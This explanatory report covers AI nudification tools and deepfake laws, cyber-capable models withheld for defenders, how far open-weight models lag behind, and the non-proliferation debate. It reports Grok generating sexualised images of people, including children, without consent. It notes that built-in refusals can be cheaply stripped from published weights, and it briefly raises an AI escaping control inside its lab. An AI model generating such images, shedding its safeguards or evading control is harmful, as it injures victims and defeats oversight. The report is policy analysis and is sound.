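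In August 2022 the British company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, which let small firms run "nudifier" websites without training their own models. Graphika, an American company that studies online networks, counted 24 million visitors to 34 such services in September 2023. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, reported finding 55 apps that could digitally undress people in photos on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store.

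Surveys give a rough idea of how many people have been victims of sexual deepfakes. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2 per cent said they had been victims. The child-safety group Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and 6 per cent said they had been. Neither figure includes victims who never found out about the deepfakes.

Women in public life face a higher risk. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked four men and 46 women, about one in six of the women, to deepfake pornography. But the count includes old search results and pages that only show a politician's portrait beside a link to a nudifier. The researchers found live fake images of eight members, all women, or about 3 per cent of the women in the parliament.

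### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* recounts that in late 2025, users found that Grok would edit photographs to make people, including children, appear undressed. Users of earlier tools had to post such images themselves, but Grok could post them on X, where anyone, including the victim, could see them.

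The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. According to Computer Weekly, 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Both groups counted images of people in swimwear or underwear, so many of the images may have been legal.

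Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. The European Commission followed on 26 January. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. By mid-January X said it had stopped Grok from making such images, and the UK government credited its own public criticism for the change. But The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) relays a Reuters finding that Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

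The formal case has moved much more slowly. Ofcom was still gathering evidence in October, nine months after the start, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had issued no provisional finding and had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom could eventually fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

Ofcom also lacked power over part of the problem. Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers material that users share with one another or find through a search. These rules don't apply when the separate Grok app makes an image for one user, though a service that produces pornography must check its users' ages. Parliament wrote the act in 2023 around social networks and search engines, before most people used chatbots.

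### Four targets for the law

Lawmakers can act against the person who makes or shares an image, the platform that hosts it, the maker of the tool, or the companies that help the toolmaker find and charge customers.

| Target | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who makes or shares an image | Federal crime to publish one, since May 2025 | Crime to share one, since 2024, and to make or request one, since February 2026 | Member states must make sharing a crime by June 2027 |
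| Platform | Must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, since May 2026 | Must limit the spread of illegal images; an April 2026 act adds a 48-hour deadline | Must act on reports, with no fixed deadline |
| Toolmaker | No federal ban; Minnesota has passed one | The April 2026 act makes it a crime to make or supply a tool | Ban since 2 December 2026 |
| App stores, search engines and payment firms | No specific federal duty | Courts can order payment firms and advertisers to cut off a site | The largest app stores and search engines must assess and reduce risks |

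For years the police often had no offence to charge. IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn* describes a woman known as Jodie who found fake sexual images of herself online beside her personal details. Her closest friend had posted them. When she went to the police, they told her nobody had committed a crime.

The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish a real or synthetic intimate image of someone without their consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). It also requires most websites and apps that host users' material to remove such images, though the victim must first find and report them. Platforms had a year to prepare for this duty. They must also remove duplicates, and face a civil penalty of $53,088 for each violation (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

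Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, goes further. Platforms must also prevent people from uploading a removed image again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), and the act is a step toward bringing chatbots under the rules on illegal content. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* lists a new offence of making, adapting or supplying a nudification tool, which individuals as well as companies can commit.

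European lawmakers agreed on the ban unusually fast. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that it was not in the Commission's original proposal of November 2025, and that member states' governments added it in March 2026, two months after the Grok episode. The European Parliament approved the final law in June. It prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

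The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the ban covers both tools built for nudification and general tools sold without reasonable safeguards. It therefore applies to chatbots like Grok. But a fake picture of someone in a bikini may show no intimate parts, so the ban could miss many of the images that caused the outcry. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

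### What enforcement has achieved

The best evidence for a removal duty predates the Take It Down Act. In 2024 Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X, then reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but had removed none of the others after three weeks. American law gives platforms a strong reason to remove material reported for copyright, so the result suggests that a legal penalty makes a large difference, though this was a small test of one platform.

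American regulators and prosecutors have begun to use the new law. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the removal duty, sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, according to Newsroom America. An Ohio man pleaded guilty in April 2026, in what prosecutors called the first conviction under the act. South Korea, which toughened its laws in 2024, has pursued many more people. Its police recorded 1,202 deepfake sex crimes that year and caught 682 suspects, about four-fifths of them teenagers. Long prison sentences are unsuitable for many offenders that young. A rise in recorded cases may reflect more reporting as well as more abuse.

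Some nudifier and deepfake websites have closed under pressure. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudifier sites, and within a year ten had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. MrDeepFakes, the largest site for deepfake pornography, shut down in May 2025 after a company it relied on withdrew its service. Apple and Google removed dozens of apps after the Tech Transparency Project's report. Sites need hosting, customers and a way to take payment, so pressure on the companies that provide these is one way to restrict them.

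Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The ten sites drew 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. Most relied on users to confirm that they had consent. When his publication, Indicator, tested ten sites with a realistic picture of an invented person, none refused it because of its content and six produced a nude for free. The test could not show whether the sites would have blocked a real victim's photograph, so Mantzarlis suggests letting regulators inspect how the sites process pictures or test them with photographs donated by volunteers.

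One day is too soon to judge a ban, but the authorities were not fully ready. The Austrian Green party complained that Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce it (Grüne, 2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but still online* (2026) reports that the only one of the ten sites to disappear was governed by Estonian law. But the Commission did approach the suppliers on the first day, asking Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudifiers out of their app stores, search results and social networks (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*).

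Sites based abroad are the hardest to deal with. In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudifier, £50,000 for failing to check users' ages. The company had already blocked British visitors. Griffiths (2026) explains in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, that recovering money from overseas sites with no British assets can be particularly difficult. Ofcom cannot seek a court order against a site that has blocked British users, even if its owner could easily lift the block. Griffiths suggests allowing orders in advance and extending them automatically to copies of a blocked site.

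Nobody has consistent figures for use of these tools before and after the laws. Graphika counted visitors to 34 services in 2023, while Indicator counted visits to ten sites in 2026, so comparing the two gives little evidence of whether use has risen. But 38 million visits in a month suggests that the laws have not yet made the tools rare.

### Free expression and wrongful removal

Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation expect the Take It Down Act to lead platforms to remove lawful material too. A platform has 48 hours to check a complaint, risks a fine if it wrongly keeps an image, and is legally protected if it removes one in good faith. The act sets no specific penalty for false complaints and gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims, opposed the removal duty for these reasons,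 though it supported the criminal offence. In March 2025 President Donald Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online than he was.

Supporters reply that a complainant must sign the request, identify the image and state in good faith that it is non-consensual. A platform can also later restore a lawful picture it removed by mistake, but it cannot retrieve a fake nude from everyone who has saved it. This difference justifies a short deadline, but not the lack of an appeal or a penalty for lying, which Congress could add without making victims wait longer.

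Bans on tools raise a different problem, because the same image editor can produce a swimwear advertisement, a medical illustration or a nude painting. In July 2026 xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban. Masnick (2026), an American technology writer, considers nudifiers harmful and has no sympathy for Musk, but he calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and thinks it violates the constitutional right to free speech. A law limited to products that are advertised for undressing people would be easier to defend, since those products have few lawful uses, but it would not have covered Grok. The European requirement for reasonable safeguards is meant to cover both kinds of tool, but cautious companies may block some legitimate pictures.

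Blocking a whole platform would affect far more speech than removing an image. For this reason, Ofcom says it is unlikely to seek blocking orders routinely.

### Models on private computers

Most of these measures depend on a company that the authorities can find, but someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer does not need a company's service. Mantzarlis found at least two websites that appeared to use Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so closing those sites would leave the model available.

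British law covers a person who makes a sexual deepfake and shows it to nobody, but the police will usually learn of it only if they share it, talk about it or come under investigation for something else. The EU's AI Act generally exempts individuals using AI for purely personal purposes, so their conduct falls under national criminal law.

Governments and payment firms can still make the specialised files used to create sexual deepfakes harder to find. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford counted almost 35,000 downloadable files that adapt image models to depict particular people, 96 per cent of them women. The files had been downloaded nearly 15 million times. In May 2025 Civitai, a large website for sharing such files, banned those depicting real people, under pressure from payment companies. The ban makes the files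 harder for new users to get but doesn't affect copies people already have. Shultz and colleagues want European rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well, though whether developers should release the weights at all is a wider question.

Posting an image creates another opportunity to enforce the law, because the platform can remove the image and its records may help the police identify the user.

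## Advanced cyber models, withheld to give defenders time

In 2022 Stability AI let anyone download its image model, and lawmakers dealt with the sexual deepfakes afterwards. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic instead withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from the public. It gave selected organisations early access so that they could repair important programs before attackers had a similar tool. A delay like this can be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything new about the danger, provided defenders use the time.

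A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the owner did not intend, such as read private files. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and a patch is an update that removes the vulnerability. Finding vulnerabilities is dual-use, because attackers and defenders can run the same search. But an attacker needs only one exploit, while defenders have to find the mistake, write a patch and persuade everyone who runs the program to install it.

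### Who got access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its early-access programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

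Anthropic attributed the model's hacking skill to its general ability to understand and change complicated programs. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, sees the same pattern across the industry, according to The Decoder. This makes the skill hard to contain, because any company that makes its model better at programming may also make it better at hacking.

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. But its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools.

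The US government also intervened that month, using export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, according to Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Anthropic made Mythos 5, the latest version, unavailable and apologised to its customers. It later restored access for some American organisations with the government's approval. The order therefore cut off defenders as well as any would-be attackers.

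Eight months after the first announcement, Anthropic was restricting the model's dangerous skills rather than the model itself. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed a second line of models, Fable, with safeguards that block or limit help in risky areas such as hacking. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos, while anyone can use Fable. This approach depends on the safeguards working, and in May Anthropic had written that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

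### Thousands of flaws found, hundreds fixed

Within a month, most of the partners had each found hundreds of serious vulnerabilities in their own software, and together they had found more than 10,000, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Outsiders cannot verify most of the partners' results. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the public count omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products.

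Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes a running total of reports and patches. The early figures are in a message archived by Openwall (2026), and the later ones are in Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
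| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers have averaged a little over three patches a day since May, and at that pace they would need nearly four years to patch the rest.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, so some are false alarms, and Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them. However, a patch protects only the people who install it, and the figures do not count installations.

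The main bottleneck is human labour. Unless Anthropic sends a report unchecked, an outside security firm must first reproduce the flaw. By November, these firms had reviewed about a sixth of the total. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Businesses that repair their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

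Critics think Glasswing has achieved little. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and calls the result a "staggering failure". Cornelißen attributes the difference between 217 and 629 to different counting methods. The 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

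VulnCheck's complaint about quality is more persuasive. The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the flaws they reviewed, but maintainers often judge a flaw harmless in practice. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to decide on nine. Cornelißen could not see the social media post behind those figures. He also cites an analysis in which Claude rated the severity of 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

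VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly listed vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the low number could also mean that the programme was working, since its purpose is to fix flaws before attackers find them.

### When rivals caught up

Anthropic's partners had the strongest known hacking model to themselves for about three weeks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. On 30 April the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

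A difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 also did better than Mythos Preview on a range of other hacking tasks. But the research group Epoch AI warns against confusing finding vulnerabilities with developing exploits. In May Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the strongest model on two new tests of exploit development, both of which the company had helped support.

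A second closed model doesn't necessarily end the defenders' head start, because OpenAI can also act against misuse. Attackers gain much more when a model of similar ability becomes open-weight.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

The AI Security Institute measured this gap in July 2026. For each new open-weight model, it looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that usually require more than ten years' experience. The second used simulated networks, including The Last Ones, which each model attempted ten times.

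| Open-weight model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The institute concluded that the best open-weight models trailed by four to seven months. In its unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

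These figures have several limits. The institute treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and a model might stall because it lost track of a long plan, not because it lacked hacking skill. None of the networks had human defenders or alarms. The testers also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Most importantly, the closed models in the comparison came out before Mythos Preview, and the institute warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

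A test later in July suggested they might take a while. The British institute and its American counterpart examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, but reached only step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In a test of exploit development, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so in about half of the 41 cases.

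The security company Irregular reached a similar view. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model's main weakness was difficulty continuing a long operation after setbacks, more than a lack of basic knowledge. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers about other subjects, which would explain why the model scored much better on general tests than on hacking tests. If that is right, blocking a model's answers about hacking also makes that skill harder for rivals to copy, but nobody has confirmed the explanation.

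By the end of the year, an open-weight model had caught up with one of the Mythos models. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two models on three new networks with stronger security. Mythos 5 dated from June, and Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On the easier of the two networks that Martin describes, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On the harder one, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

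The institute concluded that the gap had "broadly held". A separate measure from Epoch AI also puts the gap near the top of that range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares a later model, GLM-5.3, with the closed models on a combined scale of hacking ability. Defenders had about seven months between the announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to 12 months.

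Meanwhile, the closed models had moved further ahead. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that security specialists had reviewed the network's design and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

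The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result does not mean that a customer could do the same to a real company. But defenders have limited time to prepare. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. The centre expects open-weight models to match today's closed ones in 2027.

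### The case for lasting non-proliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue for restrictions that last much longer than a few months. They want governments to stop terrorists and other malicious groups from getting AI that could help cause a catastrophe, much as governments try to do with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

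Their plan includes three non-proliferation measures aimed at malicious groups. Governments would track advanced chips to keep them out of the wrong hands, developers would guard model weights against theft, and the models themselves would have safeguards against helping with attacks. The plan also includes a separate proposal for deterring rival states from racing to build superintelligence.

The strongest reason for lasting limits is that one successful attack might kill thousands or millions of people. Some defences may also take longer to build than any temporary restriction lasts. After seven months of Glasswing, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, even though software is relatively easy to repair. If a model helped someone engineer a new disease, doctors would have to develop, test and distribute a vaccine while people were already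 falling ill.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that terrorists might use AI to cause a catastrophe, but she rejects lasting restriction as the remedy. She distinguishes two kinds of policy target: a frontier target, which is whichever models are the most capable at the time, and a fixed-capability target, which is a particular ability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid.

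Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so governments can find the few companies able to afford it. But once somebody has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner writes that a task may need a world-class computing centre at first and run on a powerful gaming chip only a couple of years later. Export controls on chips might limit how many companies can train frontier models, but they cannot stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement.

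To explain why the nuclear comparison fails, she imagines a world in which bombs need less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

The AI Security Institute's cost figures support the same conclusion. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These are advertised prices, so the real costs may differ.

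Toner therefore calls the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could help power and water companies improve their security, encourage developers to build the best models into defensive software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. Against biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Toner supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer and tests that give earlier warning of new capabilities.

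Advocates of non-proliferation can reply that a buffer is useful only if it lasts long enough. Toner agrees that it might not. If AI advances very fast, several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She also thinks the disagreement is sometimes smaller than it looks. Many advocates, when pressed, say they want to delay open releases by a year or two, which is close to her position.

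Toner's argument also does not cover AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, a danger she is much less confident people could adapt to. People have long experience of adapting to tools that criminals misuse, but none of controlling machines more capable than themselves. A head start for hospitals and software companies would help little if the first such system escaped control inside the laboratory that made it. Her case against lasting non-proliferation therefore does not rule out restricting frontier models for other reasons.

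### Kapoor and Narayanan on resilience

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. Some measures make harmful use less likely, some stop it from causing damage, and others limit the consequences. For a hospital facing AI-assisted hackers, these might be laws that deter attacks, software patches that block them, and backup records that keep wards open if an attack succeeds.

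Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, put this kind of resilience first. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that non-proliferation depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. A society that relied on restricting models would be unprepared if a cheaper way of training them defeated the restriction. Nuclear controls could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI.

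Kapoor and Narayanan also expect restrictions to escalate. They think early testing of new models is a modest demand that could give defenders useful time. But to keep a capability from spreading at all, governments will have to control open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movements of researchers. They ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

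The history of Mythos partly supports this warning. Within three months of Anthropic's voluntary restriction, the US government had used export controls to decide who could have the model. But it later lifted those controls, so one restriction does not always lead to a stricter one.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the automated tools that have for years searched programs for flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone, including criminals, could download these tools, but software makers used them more effectively, so they became mainly defensive. The comparison is useful but incomplete, since those tools found flaws and did not plan and carry out a whole attack, as Mythos Preview did in The Last Ones. Kapoor and Narayanan also note that attackers can use a new capability at once, while defenders often work in organisations that are slow to change, and they do not expect a smooth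 transition.

Resilience is also harder politically, because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, businesses and local authorities, while a restriction falls on a few companies and is easier to announce. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the US government has done little so far. They call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and want schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses to get AI-assisted security testing as well. Many of these organisations already cannot defend themselves adequately, and a longer delay would not help them unless somebody also paid for the security work.

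## Open-weight models, which cannot be recalled

Anthropic could withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026, and switch off its successor in June, because it had never published the weights. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer and any government that regulates it permanently lose both options.

### Why publication is a one-way step

People who download a popular model soon adapt it, shrink it to run on cheaper machines and post their own versions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another congressional committee spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. They point out that someone can download a model once, rename it and build it into products without ever disclosing its origin. By contrast, telephone companies could find the Chinese-made network equipment that Congress paid $5 billion to replace.

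The developer cannot monitor these copies or stop people from removing their built-in refusals of dangerous requests. According to the committees, removing the refusals from one leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars of computing.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contrasts open-weight models with ordinary open-source software, which generally becomes more secure when many people can review it. Publishing a patch helps software users because they want the repaired version, but someone who wants a model for attacks has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

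Published models become somewhat less dangerous over time as defenders fix the flaws the models can find. The most capable ones can also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). But hardware gets cheaper, and a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus would remain useful for that purpose for years.

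### Safeguards built in before release

If users can remove a model's refusals, developers could instead try to keep it from learning dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and for some models they first removed documents on dangerous biology from the training data. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the training compute. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

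The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material they had missed. The models resisted training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a request, for example by a search tool. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and a larger one might infer more of the missing material.

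Filters also make mistakes, and a model can learn a good deal from a few missed documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov and colleagues tried to confine unwanted knowledge to particular parameters during training and then delete those parameters. This method worked better than filtering when documents were wrongly labelled, but they tested it only on small models.

Both methods suit subjects that developers can separate from the rest of a model's knowledge, such as detailed virology, which most users never need. Hacking ability is harder to remove because, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview, it comes from general programming skill.

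Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers adapted a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The adapted model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and only slightly ahead of existing open-weight models in biology. This is a better test than checking whether the model refuses dangerous requests, because it estimates what an attacker could do with the weights. But attackers can keep trying for years, using techniques that were unknown when the developer ran its tests.

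### The American dispute of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 China's Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which independent tests placed within one generation of the best American models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the company published the weights on 27 July. American officials were already accusing Chinese companies of improper distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Some officials suggested they would retaliate with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press.

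Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other organisations responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By early August, 235 companies had signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed but Anthropic did not.

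The signatories accepted that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is reasonable for models no more capable than those already public, but for a more dangerous model it would mean waiting to act until thousands of people had copies. Some signatories have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents out computers that use them.

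Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement the company published. He denied ever having advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it could take years.

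| Proposal | What it would restrict | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ban that some US officials reportedly considered | American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models | American open-weight models |
| Open letter | Unlawful extraction of value from closed models, through targeted legal and commercial measures | Publication of weights; legitimate distillation |
| Amodei's statement | Sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China; industrial-scale distillation; release of highly capable models, open or closed, before safety testing | Less capable models; open weights as a category |

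Amodei's statement did not set a pass mark for the tests or specify what would happen to a model that failed. If failure blocked publication, the test would in effect be a licensing requirement. It would probably be hardest for open models to pass, because their developers cannot add safeguards or watch for misuse after release. Anthropic sells closed models, so such a rule could burden some of its competitors more.

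In September, lawmakers considered blocking the release of unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but wants their developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

### China's balance between openness and control

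Webster points out that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, so it evidently considers the risks acceptable so far. Open models have brought those companies users and attention abroad, even though the companies lack enough advanced chips to easily serve customers and train new models at the same time. The models also put pressure on American companies' prices.

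In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called both for openness and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to prompt a crackdown than political dissent, which the state already has many ways to monitor.

On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It would also prohibit exports of the technology behind AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Other important models would fall into a restricted category.

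The draft would still permit much openness. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft does not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps, or technology that is already public. Open-source exports would get simplified licences. But according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), companies had to begin registering certain transfers abroad immediately, and an account linked to state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly.

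Moonshot still published the weights of the more powerful Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the draft has not stopped Chinese releases. The Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is showing it could stop them. Registration lets officials object before publication, the only time an objection can keep the weights from spreading.

### What export controls can still reach

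American export rules generally exempt software and information that anyone can obtain freely. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rules left out open-source AI, according to Just Security. The Trump administration scrapped the rules in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of them.

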